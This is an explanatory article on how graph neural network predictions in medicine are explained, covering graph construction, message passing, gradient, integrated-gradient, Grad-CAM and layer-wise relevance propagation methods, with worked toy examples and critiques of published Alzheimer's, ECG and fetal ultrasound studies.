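# Explaining the predictions of graph neural networks in medicine, one patient at a time

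## What does a graph neural network compute about a patient, and what can be explained?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, with links between some of them, called edges. Each node has numbers, called its features. The network updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, usually several times, and makes a prediction from the result. A lot of medical data can be represented as graphs. Proteins bind to other proteins, the cells of a tumour sit next to other cells, and the twelve leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG) all record the same heart from different angles.

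A trained GNN outputs only a diagnosis or a risk score. To find out what a prediction is based on, researchers run an explainer, a procedure that takes the trained network and one of its predictions and gives each node, edge or feature a score, called an attribution, for its part in that prediction. Suppose a model uses a patient's ECG to predict a heart attack in the front wall of the heart, and the highest attributions fall on the chest leads V1 to V4. A cardiologist will recognise these as the leads that textbooks use for that diagnosis. The match is reassuring, but it does not prove that the network computed its answer from those leads.

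### How patients become graphs

An attribution is hard to interpret without knowing what the graph's nodes represent. *Graph AI in Medicine* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to include a patient's data: building a graph for that patient alone, mapping the patient's measurements onto a graph shared by all patients, or linking patients by similarity.

Tissue samples are a clear case of one graph per patient. In *SpaCEy links spatial tissue patterns to clinical outcomes*, each node is a single cell, its features are the amounts of various proteins measured there, and Delaunay triangulation, a geometric procedure, joins neighbouring cells. Two patients' graphs then have different numbers of nodes, and no cell in one corresponds to any particular cell in the other. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2021), in *Graph-Based Deep Learning for Medical Diagnosis and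 Analysis*, describe the usual way to build brain graphs from functional MRI, a scan that tracks brain activity over time. The nodes are brain regions, and the edges record how strongly the activity of two regions correlates. If the same atlas of regions is used for every patient, the hippocampus is the same node in each graph, while the edges differ. Researchers must also choose how strong a correlation has to be to count as an edge. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, points out that this threshold measurably changes the results and that researchers rarely justify it.

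In other models, every patient's graph has the same nodes and edges, and only the values attached to them differ. In a protein network, for example, the edges are interactions that experiments have measured or software has inferred, and each patient's own gene or protein measurements are the node features. ECG models can work the same way. *xGNN4MI* (Maurer, Hempel and colleagues, 2026) cuts a ten-second ECG into 25 pieces of 400 milliseconds and makes a node for each lead in each piece, which gives 300 nodes. It connects the six limb leads to one another, does the same for the six chest leads, and links the two groups through leads I, aVF, V4 and V5. Further edges connect the pieces over time. Because these edges are the same for every patient, two patients can receive different predictions only if their signals differ.

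People choose how to build a fixed graph, though it can look like a fact about the body. *Graph Learning in Bioinformatics* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes graph construction as a modelling decision that strongly influences what the network learns and how one can interpret it. Biological networks are also incomplete, and an explainer cannot give a high edge score to an interaction that is missing from the graph.

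In a population graph, by contrast, each patient is a single node. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe subjects, both patients and healthy controls, as nodes with their own features and with edges between those who resemble each other. The diagnosis is then a label on a node. This helps when few patients have a confirmed diagnosis, since *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* notes that known labels can spread along the edges to similar patients. An explanation of such a model may point to other people instead of to anything in the patient's own body. For example, a woman may count as high-risk partly because of two men of her age scanned at the same site. Bahi warns that edges based on demographic similarity can entrench demographic structure in the predictions. A new patient was not in the graph when the model was trained, so the hospital has to rebuild the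 graph and retrain, or use a model designed to add new patients.

### Message passing and readout

These models share a core step called message passing. In each round, or layer, every node collects something from each of its neighbours, adds it all up, and combines the total with its own numbers. In symbols, for a node v:

m(v) = sum of M(h(v), h(u), e(u,v)) over all neighbours u of v

new h(v) = U(h(v), m(v))

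Here h(v) stands for the node's current numbers, which at the start are simply its features, and e(u,v) for any features on the edge. M and U are functions that the network learns in training, and they are the same for all nodes. When the prediction concerns a whole graph, such as a tissue sample, a final step called readout turns all the node results into one output:

y = R(h of every node)

*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out this scheme and fitted at least eight earlier models into it.

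The sum matters because it is the same whatever order the neighbours are in, and the cells in a tissue sample have no natural order. Averages and maxima also have this property, but an average drops the number of neighbours, and a maximum keeps only the largest value. The readout varies too. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) computes a readout after every round and joins them together, on the grounds that early rounds sometimes generalise better. Maurer and colleagues instead join all the node results into one long list. This works because V1 always occupies the same place in the list, but it would make no sense for cells.

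After L rounds, a node's numbers depend only on nodes up to L links away. In a population graph, this means that only data from patients within L links of a given patient can have affected that patient's prediction. Most GNNs are only a few layers deep. Johnson and colleagues attribute this partly to the computation that deeper networks require and partly to over-smoothing, in which the numbers of different nodes become so alike after many rounds that the network can no longer distinguish the nodes.

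### A model small enough to work out by hand

It helps to have a case where the right answer is known. Take three brain regions, A, B and C, with edges A–B and B–C. Each region has one value. There is one round of message passing:

h = ReLU(2 × own value − sum of neighbours' values)

ReLU replaces any negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. The readout adds the three h to give the disease score y, and the model predicts disease when y exceeds 3. Patient 1 has the values 3, 1 and 1.

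| Region | Own value | Sum of neighbours' values | 2 × own − sum | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So h = (5, 0, 1), y = 6, and the model predicts disease.

The model responds to a region that stands out from its neighbours. B adds to the score only if its value is above the average of A and C. The threshold is lower for A and C, which have one neighbour each, so C adds 1 even though its value only equals B's. A patient with the value 1 in all three regions would get y = 2 and no diagnosis. B is difficult for an explainer because its value affects the score even though its own h is zero in patient 1. The model subtracts B's value when computing h for both A and C.

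### Post-hoc explainers, built-in explanations and attention

A real GNN has thousands of learned weights, so nobody can read its rule off this way. Researchers explain its predictions in two ways. One is to use a post-hoc explainer, which is applied after training and doesn't change the model, so it works with GNNs that already exist. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a review of dementia research, stresses this advantage. The other way is to build the explanation into the model. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, describe the usual design, which has two parts trained together. One part selects a piece of the input graph, and the other makes its prediction from that piece, which serves as the explanation.

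Built-in explanations have an advantage in principle, because the prediction has to pass through the explanation. Kakkad and colleagues say that building in the explanation often makes the model less accurate, while post-hoc explainers can pick up features that only correlate with the task. The built-in design also gives only a limited guarantee of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model computed. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested several such models and found limitations in both the models and the measures of faithfulness.

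Post-hoc explainers also differ in the access they need. Some use the network's internal weights or gradients. Others only feed the network altered inputs and observe the output, which is all a hospital could do with a vendor's closed model.

Attention is the built-in mechanism that medical papers most readily present as an explanation. In a graph attention network, a node does not simply add up its neighbours' numbers. The network learns a weight for each neighbour, computed from the features of both nodes:

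new h(v) = σ(sum of α(u,v) × W h(u) over the neighbours u)

W is a learned transformation, σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, and the weights α at each node are positive and add up to 1. The weight α(u,v) is an uncertain measure of the importance of the edge from u to v, and Bahi calls the weights a "first, if unreliable" handle on what the model does. *Bridging Accuracy and Explainability in EEG-based Graph Attention Network for Depression Detection* (2025), however, counts attention as inherent interpretability and reports it next to the output of a post-hoc explainer.

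The formula shows part of the problem. The weight multiplies the message W h(u), so a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing when the message is close to zero. The weights must also add up to 1, even when all of a node's neighbours are uninformative.

Stacking layers adds another problem, as an example in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows. In a two-layer network, the edge from node 40 to node 27 has an attention weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Averaging the two, which is the common practice, gives about 0.58. But in the second layer, node 27 keeps its own earlier state with a weight of only 0.25, so the edge's first-layer contribution shrinks to 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Adding the 0.25 from the second layer gives 0.475. An edge one link further out gets only the reduced first-layer contribution.

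Shin and colleagues tested whether this matters by weakening one edge at a time and recording how far the model's confidence fell. On Cora, a network of scientific papers and their citations, the averaged weights of a two-layer graph attention network had a correlation of 0.18 with that fall, while the corrected scores reached 0.85. Shin and colleagues conclude that attention networks are highly explainable when the weights are combined properly. But in their results for GATv2, a later variant of the architecture, the corrected scores had a correlation of only 0.10, although they still did well at identifying the edges whose weakening flips the prediction. None of these tests used medical data, but averaged attention weights are no better justified in a medical paper.

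The argument over whether attention explains a model's predictions started in language processing. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention patterns could give equivalent predictions, and that learned attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on how explanation is defined. They proposed their own tests, and because the alternative patterns did poorly on one of them, they argued that the earlier result does not show attention is useless. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) still treats the question as open for graph networks. It also cites an experiment by Akula and Zhu in which attention did not increase people's trust more than other methods did. The safe course for a clinical reader is to treat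 an attention map as a hypothesis about the model and check it by other means.

### What an explanation can score

Many explainers score nodes, such as brain regions or cells. Others score edges, which in the toy model would mean scoring the effect of the link A–B on the prediction for patient 1. When nodes carry many numbers, called features, an explainer can score those too. The explainer in the SpaCEy study produces masks for both the edges and the protein measurements. A mask is a set of weights between 0 and 1 that scale down parts of the input.

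Some methods return a subgraph, a connected piece of the graph, because parts can matter together even when none matters much alone. A few score walks, the routes that information takes from node to node through the layers. With two rounds of message passing, C could influence A through B, and a walk-based method would score the route C→B→A separately from B→A. Kakkad and colleagues list GNN-LRP, which traces relevance backwards through the network, as a method that scores walks.

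An explanation can give every part of the input a graded score or select the parts that matter to the prediction. It can also be a counterfactual, a change to the input that would have led to a different prediction. For example, if region A's value in patient 1 had been 1.5 instead of 3, y would have been exactly 3 and the model would not have predicted disease. Johnson and colleagues think clinicians may particularly need counterfactuals, since diagnosis involves weighing alternative outcomes.

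### One patient, a group, or the whole model

All of these scores can be used to explain a single prediction for a single input. This is called an individual, "instance-level" or "local" explanation, and Johnson and colleagues note that most explainers for graphs produce this kind. For patient 1, the explanation might be that region A, which has a value of 3 while a neighbour has a value of 1, supplied five of the six points. A model-level or "global" explanation describes how the model behaves over all inputs. For the toy model, the global explanation is that it responds to regions that stand out from their neighbours.

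A group-level explanation lies in between and summarises what matters across a set of patients, such as all those with one diagnosis. Maurer and colleagues ran GNNExplainer, which looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to keep the prediction, on 535 recordings from a test of heart-attack location and averaged the results. The average importance was highest in leads V1 to V3 for attacks in the front wall and septum, and shifted to leads such as III and aVR for attacks in the lower wall. The 535 recordings were those the model had classified correctly out of 683, so the averages cannot show what went wrong in the other 148.

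Averaging across patients also requires nodes that match. ECG lead V1 is the same lead in every patient, but cell number 212 in one tumour has no counterpart in another, so researchers using cell graphs first have to group the nodes, for example by cell type.

The kind of explanation people need depends on their job. According to Johnson and colleagues, clinicians use an explanation alongside their own observations and other tools to assess a patient, and it has to fit with existing medical knowledge. They therefore need individual explanations. People looking for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease, need group-level explanations because they want patterns that recur across patients and are preferably new. Developers and auditors want to know how the model can fail, so they need explanations of its general behaviour, plus individual explanations for the failures they find.

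A cardiologist, a researcher and an auditor could each interpret a high score for lead aVR in the ECG study differently. The textbook leads for a lower-wall heart attack are II, III and aVF, so a cardiologist who sees aVR ranked near the top for a patient has reason to hesitate. Maurer and colleagues read it more as a researcher would and suggest that the model may have picked up a sign of cardiogenic shock, a dangerous complication that earlier work had linked to aVR. An auditor might start from the same paper's observation that four of the twelve leads are redundant because they can be calculated from the others. A high score for aVR may then partly reflect the other limb leads.

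## What does the gradient of a prediction show?

The most direct way to score a lead, a brain region or a cell is to calculate how much the prediction would change if its value changed slightly. This is a derivative, and the derivatives for all the inputs form the gradient. The software that trains a neural network already computes derivatives with respect to the network's weights, so it can also compute them with respect to a patient's data. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every node.

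In the toy model, patient 1 has the values 3, 1 and 1 in regions A, B and C, and B's own h is zero. Near these values the score is

y = (2A − B) + 0 + (2C − B) = 2A − 2B + 2C

and the gradient is (2, −2, 2). A small rise in A or C raises the score by twice as much, and a small rise in B lowers it by twice as much. The three derivatives are equal in size, even though A is the only region that stands out in this patient.

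### Saliency and its variants

A map of these derivatives is called a saliency map. Nodes usually have several features, so researchers need a rule for turning several derivatives into one score. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, use the squared norm, under the name sensitivity analysis:

saliency(v) = sum of (∂y/∂x(v,k))² over all features k

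Here x(v,k) is feature k of node v. For patient 1 the result is 4 for every region, and the signs are lost. *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) instead sets negative derivatives to zero before taking the norm, to keep only the features that push the score up. That gives (2, 0, 2), so region B is missing from the map even though the model subtracts its value twice.

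Guided backpropagation removes negative derivatives earlier, at each step of the backward pass. Baldassarre and Azizpour note that this focuses the explanation on features that raise the output. However, it can also miss some of those features. If a region D suppresses an internal unit that in turn suppresses the disease score, raising D raises the score, so D's ordinary derivative is positive. But the score's derivative with respect to the internal unit is negative, so guided backpropagation sets it to zero and leaves D out of the explanation.

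### What would change the score and what made it up

Baldassarre and Azizpour use a simulated epidemic to show what sensitivity analysis leaves out. Their network predicts who will be ill after one round of infection, in which sick people infect their contacts unless the contact is immune or the link is "virtual". In one case, person 1 infects person 2. Sensitivity analysis gave high relevance to person 2, because the network would predict a stronger infection if person 2 had been sicker at the start. This describes the network correctly, but it doesn't explain why person 2 fell ill.

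Multiplying each derivative by the actual value of the input gets closer to a reason. This is called gradient × input:

attribution(v) = sum of x(v,k) × ∂y/∂x(v,k) over all features k

For patient 1 it gives (6, −2, 2). Region A added six points, B took two away and C added two, which makes up the score of 6. Unlike the plain gradient, these numbers don't change if someone records brain volumes in cubic centimetres instead of cubic millimetres.

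The attributions add up to the score because the toy model has no constant terms. If the readout always added 1, the score would be 7, but the attributions would still add up to 6. The attributions also depend on what an input of zero means. Researchers often rescale features so that zero is the average over all patients. A region with an exactly average value then gets an attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

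### Noise and saturation

A derivative describes the model only near the patient's actual values. For patient 1, the derivative of −2 suggests that raising B from 1 to 3 would lower the score from 6 to 2 and remove the diagnosis. The score would actually be 5, because it falls to 4 as B rises to 2, then climbs again as B starts to stand out from its own neighbours and its h becomes positive.

The derivative also jumps at that point, from −2 when B is 1.99 to +1 when B is 2.01, while the score is about 4 in both cases. Two scans of the same person could easily differ by that much. A large network has many such switching points, which is one reason gradient maps tend to look noisy. Pope and colleagues say that gradient maps may need smoothing, and cite an argument that the maps represent noise more than signal.

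Another problem is saturation, which occurs when an output levels off. Say the toy model converts its score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(3−y)), so that a score of 3 means 50%. Patient 1 has a probability of 0.95, and the derivatives of that probability are (0.09, −0.09, 0.09). A patient with the value 5 in region A has a probability of 0.999, but the derivatives are about fifty times smaller, so the saliency map is fainter even though the evidence is stronger. Pope and colleagues avoid this by differentiating the score instead of the probability, but units inside the network can still saturate.

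### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by looking at more than one point. The user picks a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient's data x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂F/∂x(i) at x′ + a(x − x′), for a from 0 to 1

F is the model's output, i is one input number, and a is the fraction of the path covered. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the patient and the baseline, a property called completeness. With a baseline of zero in all regions, the toy model's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.95 along the path. Integrated gradients divide this rise into roughly 0.9 for A, −0.3 for B and 0.3 for C. Gradient × input attributions for the same probability would add up to only 0.27.

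In practice, software adds up the gradients at a finite number of points. *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* (2025), which works with brain images, not graphs, uses 50 points. Each point needs its own pass through the network, so the method takes far more computation than a saliency map.

Choosing the baseline is harder. If we explain patient 1's score instead of the probability, a baseline of zero gives (6, −2, 2), the same as gradient × input. A baseline of 1 in every region gives (4, 0, 0), because only A differs from it. Both are correct, but the first explains the score's difference from 0, while the second explains its difference from 2, the score of a brain with a value of 1 in every region. A doctor who wants to know how a patient differs from healthy people needs the second kind of baseline.

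The study of brain images does this, with the average scan of cognitively normal people as its baseline. Balaji, Song and colleagues (2026) use zero instead in *An interpretable physics-informed graph neural network for forecasting longitudinal tau progression*. Their graph network predicts how much tau, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, will build up in 66 brain regions over a year. They describe the zero baseline as a brain without tau, but they also rescale each person's values so that the lowest region is 0 and the highest is 1. Zero everywhere therefore means that the whole brain is at the level of that person's least affected region, which varies from person to person.

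### CAM and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) starts from the nodes' numbers after the last round of message passing, instead of the raw inputs. It works only if the network then averages each feature over all nodes and computes the score as a weighted sum of those averages. If w(k) is the weight of feature k, then

CAM(v) = ReLU(sum of w(k) × h(v,k) over all features k)

Many networks have extra layers between the average and the score, and for these CAM has no single weight to use. Grad-CAM gets around this by replacing w(k) with an average derivative:

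α(k) = average of ∂y/∂h(v,k) over all nodes v

Grad-CAM(v) = ReLU(sum of α(k) × h(v,k) over all features k)

Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internal numbers and gradients, but it doesn't require a particular kind of readout. Pope and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM and CAM produce equivalent maps when Grad-CAM uses the last layer of a network that CAM can handle. In the toy model, every h goes straight into the sum, so α is 1 and Grad-CAM gives (5, 0, 1).

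| Method | A | B | C | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −2 | 2 | Effect of a small change in each value |
| Gradient × input | 6 | −2 | 2 | Contribution of each region's own value |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Contribution of each difference from the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | 5 | 0 | 1 | Contribution of each node after message passing |

The last row also adds up to 6, but it divides the score differently. A's score of 5 is 2 × 3 − 1, so it includes part of B's negative effect. C's score includes the rest, and B looks irrelevant. Similarly, a hippocampus that is bright on a Grad-CAM map may get part of its score from other regions. *Supplementary Material for Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (Jaume, Pati and colleagues, 2021) computes a map for every layer of its tumour-cell networks and averages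 the maps to get smoother scores. It also describes Grad-CAM++, a variant that gives each node its own weight when averaging the derivatives.

The name "Grad-CAM" covers more than one calculation. *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Built by Multiscale Atlases for Brain Disorder Diagnosis* (2022) multiplies each node's numbers by that node's own derivatives, without first averaging the derivatives over nodes. *DS-GCNs* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2020) does much the same. Averaging first makes no difference if the readout is an average or a sum, because the derivative is then the same at every node. It matters in models that join all the node results into one long list, as the ECG model of Maurer and colleagues does. In that model, a feature might raise the score in lead V1 and lower it in lead III, and averaging the two derivatives could cancel them out.

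### Derivatives for edges

All of this assumes that an input can change by a small amount, but in many medical graphs an edge is either present or absent. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that if edges carry no features, or all carry the same ones, no gradient reaches them, even though the network uses the fact that they exist. They suggest collecting explanations at the intermediate rounds of message passing, where the importance of a connection should become visible.

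We can also treat an edge as having a strength, currently 1, and differentiate the score with respect to that strength. For the edge A–B in patient 1, the derivative is −1, which suggests that deleting the edge would raise the score from 6 to 7. The score would actually rise to 8, because without A as a neighbour, B is no longer overshadowed and its own h goes from 0 to 1. The derivative doesn't capture this because it measures the effect of weakening the edge slightly, which can't happen in a graph where edges are either present or absent.

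Edges that record a measured connection strength are easier to handle. *Anatomical-connectivity-guided functional connectivity reveals task-relevant pathways during proactive task-switching* (2026), a study of how people switch between mental tasks, applies integrated gradients to connection features, with a baseline of zero. Some researchers avoid derivatives. According to *Interpretable graph-based models on multimodal biomedical data integration* (2026), a review, Qu and colleagues removed one edge at a time from every patient's graph, retrained the model and recorded how its performance changed. This shows whether a model can perform well without the edge, but it does not explain the original model's prediction for one patient, because the retrained model may have learned to use other edges instead.

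Max pooling causes a related problem. If a node keeps only the largest message from its neighbours, the gradient flows back only to the neighbour that sent it. In the simulated epidemic, a person with several sick contacts would appear to have caught the disease from only one of them.

### Grad-CAM in Alzheimer's disease

Several groups have applied Grad-CAM to brain graphs in Alzheimer's disease, and they report different regions as important. Xing and colleagues trained a network to distinguish patients from healthy controls, using the volume of each brain region as a node feature and changing correlations in brain activity as edges. It classified 90% of 80 test subjects correctly. The left hippocampus ranked first in the average map, which is plausible because the hippocampus is important for memory and shrinks early in the disease. But the average covers all 80 people, 44 of whom were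 healthy. Xing and colleagues also differentiated the probability of disease instead of the raw score, and because the probability saturates, the people about whom the model was most certain may have counted least.

*Interpretable Graph Convolutional Network of Multi-Modality Brain Imaging for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) combined MRI with two kinds of PET scan from 755 people. Its maps highlighted the putamen and the pallidum, two deep brain structures better known for their role in movement, in patients with Alzheimer's disease, people with mild cognitive impairment and healthy controls. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these regions are important for telling the groups apart. This could be true, because the same region can push one person's prediction towards "healthy" and another's towards "Alzheimer's". But Grad-CAM multiplies by the node's numbers,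 so a region whose numbers are large in everyone could also stand out in every group. Replacing the putamen's values with typical ones and checking whether predictions change would help to settle this. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Xing and colleagues report such a test, so readers can judge their maps only by how plausible the highlighted regions are.

*Graph neural networks in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* (Ali, Piana and colleagues, 2025), a review of 73 studies, describes another study that used Grad-CAM on functional MRI. It reports that this study, by Wang, Xin and colleagues (2023), found the hippocampus and the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe, significant.

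*A novel spatiotemporal graph convolutional network framework for functional connectivity biomarkers identification* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these studies, used functional MRI from 2,272 people at six sites. The ten regions that Grad-CAM most often highlighted for mild cognitive impairment included the cuneus, the paracentral lobule and the posterior cingulate gyrus, but not the hippocampus. The study did not test whether the network relied on these regions, but it did measure how efficiently they connect to the rest of the brain. In people who were healthy or mildly impaired, this efficiency correlated with scores on a cognitive test in seven of the regions, but the strongest correlation was 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The result was stronger for progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease, where a risk model based on such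 connection measures had a hazard ratio of 3.9 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.8).

These tests support a link between the regions and Alzheimer's disease. They don't show that the network used those regions, because a region can be related to the disease without affecting a given model's predictions. The maps differ between studies, but this doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. Shrinkage of the hippocampus shows up directly in brain volumes, whereas a model of brain activity may pick up something else. The studies also compared different groups of people and used different versions of Grad-CAM, so no single list can be taken as the regions that matter in Alzheimer's disease.

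Balaji and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using integrated gradients instead of Grad-CAM. They trained three versions of their tau model on the same data from 462 people. The first was trained on the data alone. The training of the second also favoured predictions that fit an equation in which tau diffuses along connections and grows locally, and the training of the third favoured predictions that fit a model of tau as an infection. The researchers had no correct attributions to compare with, so they checked whether the top-ranked regions were among 18 that earlier research links to tau. All three versions tended to rank those regions highly, and the tendency was strongest in the diffusion version.

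The most important edges, however, differed between the two versions. Of the diffusion version's top 50, 17 joined two of the 18 expected regions. None of the infection version's top 50 did, and 45 of them joined two regions outside the expected set. Yet the two versions were similarly accurate, explaining 85% and 82% of the variation in tau change on average. Balaji and colleagues find each pattern consistent with the equation behind it. That is reasonable, but if such different patterns can both count as sensible, a sensible pattern is weak evidence about how tau spreads. The attributions seem to reflect the assumptions built into each model at least as much as the disease.

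Researchers have used the same approach for psychiatric conditions. *Graph Convolutional Networks Reveal Network-Level Functional Dysconnectivity in Schizophrenia* (2022) averages CAM scores across subjects and reports the top ten brain regions. *Universum Inspired Graph Contrast Learning for Major Depressive Disorder Identification* (2026) uses a method like Grad-CAM to check whether a depression model relies mainly on neurobiologically plausible regions. The paper uses this method instead of integrated gradients because it requires little enough computation to run on many people, but acknowledges that the scores leave out edges.

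### Fetal ultrasound

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Cognitive Explainer for Fetal ultrasound images classifier Based on Medical Concepts*, applied gradient methods to a different kind of graph. During a pregnancy scan, the sonographer must find certain standard views of the fetus before taking measurements. For the abdominal view, they look for the stomach bubble, the umbilical vein and the spine. Wang and colleagues collected images from 1,070 women and located such structures using anatomical knowledge about position, shape and brightness. Each structure became a node, with features from an image-recognition network, and the edges described how the structures relate. A graph network then classified the view. One version correctly classified 96% of test images from the hospital that supplied the training data and 85% of images from a second hospital.

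They compared sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Their formula for sensitivity analysis multiplies the gradient by the node's numbers, so it is closer to gradient × input. In the abdominal example, all three methods highlighted the spine, but only Grad-CAM picked out the stomach bubble. A sonographer would probably prefer the Grad-CAM map because it is closer to the textbook list. It is unclear whether that map also explains the network better. In such a small graph, message passing quickly mixes the nodes' information, so the stomach bubble's score could come partly from the vein and the spine.

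Five doctors compared the graph explanations for 100 randomly chosen images of each type with heat maps from two methods that highlight pixels. All five considered the graph explanations more clinically useful. Wang and colleagues did not test whether removing a highlighted structure changed the prediction. The doctors' approval is also less informative than it seems, because the researchers had chosen the nodes to match what sonographers look for. If the network was relying on a shadow or another artefact in the image, no node would represent it, and the explanation would still show an anatomical structure.

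## How is a prediction traced back through the layers?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a patient's score and works backwards through the network. It divides the score among units, the individual numbers that the network computes, in proportion to each unit's contribution to the layer above. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among that unit's inputs, and repeats this until it reaches the patient's data. If no relevance is lost between layers, the total is the same in every layer, and the relevance assigned to the patient's data adds up to the score.

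If x(i) is the value of input i and w(i,j) is the weight that links it to unit j, its contribution is z(i,j) = x(i) × w(i,j). The basic rule is

R(i) = sum of R(j) × z(i,j) / z(j) over all units j

where R is relevance and z(j) is the sum of all contributions to unit j.

For patient 1, the score of 6 first splits into the three h values, 5 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. A's h of 5 came from a contribution of 6 from A's own value and −1 from B's, so the rule gives A 5 × 6/5 = 6 and B 5 × (−1/5) = −1. C's h of 1 splits into 2 for C and another −1 for B. The totals are 6 for A, −2 for B and 2 for C, the same as gradient × input.

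Baldassarre and Azizpour's simulated epidemic shows how such a division differs from a saliency map. Sensitivity analysis had pointed to person 2's own state. LRP explained the infection much more as a doctor would, giving positive relevance to person 1's illness and to the link between them not being virtual, and negative relevance to person 2's initial good health.

### Rules for positive and negative contributions

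The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 100 from one input and −99.9 from another, z(j) is only 0.1, and the rule multiplies the unit's relevance by 1,000 for the first input and by −999 for the second. Several other rules avoid this problem.

The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z(j):

R(i) = sum of R(j) × z(i,j) / (z(j) + ε)

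With ε = 1, the factor of 1,000 falls to about 91. Some relevance disappears, so the attributions no longer add up to the score. Baldassarre and Azizpour print this rule with positive contributions only, but their maps also contain negative relevance, so they presumably used the usual form.

The gamma rule strengthens positive weights before it divides the relevance. It replaces each weight w with

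w + γ × max(0, w)

in both the numerator and the denominator. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, use this rule for graph networks. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows, negative contributions matter less and less. The user has to choose γ. Schnake and colleagues set it to 3 for a text classifier, and to 2 and 1 in the two layers of another network.

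The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

R(i) = sum of R(j) × [α × z⁺(i,j) / z⁺(j) + β × z⁻(i,j) / z⁻(j)], with α + β = 1

Here z⁺ keeps only the positive contributions and z⁻ only the negative ones. A common choice is α = 2 and β = −1. The z+ rule sets α to 1 and β to 0, which drops the negative contributions.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
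| Basic | 6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 5 | −1.33 | 1 | 4.67 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 5.45 | −0.79 | 1.33 | 6 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 10 | −6 | 2 | 6 |
| z+ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

All five rows describe the same network and patient. The alpha-beta row overstates B's effect. B lowered A's h by only 1, but it was the only negative input there, so the rule assigned it the entire negative share of 5. Baldassarre and Azizpour also found this rule unstable when many inputs or weights are zero, which is common with categorical features.

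### Neighbours, constants and zeros

LRP treats message passing like any other sum. If λ(u,v) is the strength of the edge from u to v, neighbour u receives this fraction of the relevance that belongs to v's combined total:

λ(u,v) × h(u) / sum of λ(u′,v) × h(u′) over all neighbours u′

If the total carries a relevance of 4, and two neighbours with equally strong edges have values of 3 and 1, they receive relevances of 3 and 1. Some networks combine neighbours and apply learned weights in a single layer. For these, Schnake and colleagues multiply the edge strength λ, the neighbour's value h and the adjusted weight, and divide the relevance in proportion to the product.

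Max pooling passes the gradient to only one neighbour, and LRP can likewise assign relevance to only one. To avoid this, Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest searching for every neighbour whose message would have led to a similar prediction if the network had chosen it, and dividing the relevance among them. For a person with three sick contacts, the explanation would then show all three as possible sources of infection.

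The method must also specify whether to count a unit's constant term when dividing relevance among its inputs. Suppose the inputs contribute 3 and the constant adds 2. If the denominator includes the constant, the inputs receive only three fifths of the relevance, and the rest stays with the constant, which carries no information about the patient. If the denominator excludes the constant, the inputs receive all the relevance, including the two fifths that came from the constant.

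An input of zero contributes nothing, so it can never receive relevance. Baldassarre and Azizpour therefore coded yes-or-no features as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. In a medical model that codes the absence of a mutation as 0, LRP could not assign any relevance to that absence, even if the network relied on it to predict a good prognosis.

### Scoring walks instead of nodes

A node score doesn't show whether a brain region matters by itself or because of its connections. Schnake and colleagues developed GNN-LRP to separate the two. It scores walks, which are sequences of nodes with one node for each layer, including the input. A walk can stay at the same node from one layer to the next.

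To score a walk, GNN-LRP starts from the score and keeps only the relevance that reaches the walk's last node. It divides this among the node's neighbours, keeps only the part that goes to the walk's previous node, and continues down to the input. In the toy model, which has a single round of message passing, the basic rule gives four walks a score other than zero:

- A→A: 6
- B→A: −1
- C→C: 2
- B→C: −1

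Half of B's −2 comes from its effect on A and half from its effect on C. Adding up the walks by their first node gives the node scores (6, −2, 2), and adding them up by their last node gives the Grad-CAM scores (5, 0, 1). The z+ rule also gives (5, 0, 1), but it does so because each node's only positive input in this model is its own value.

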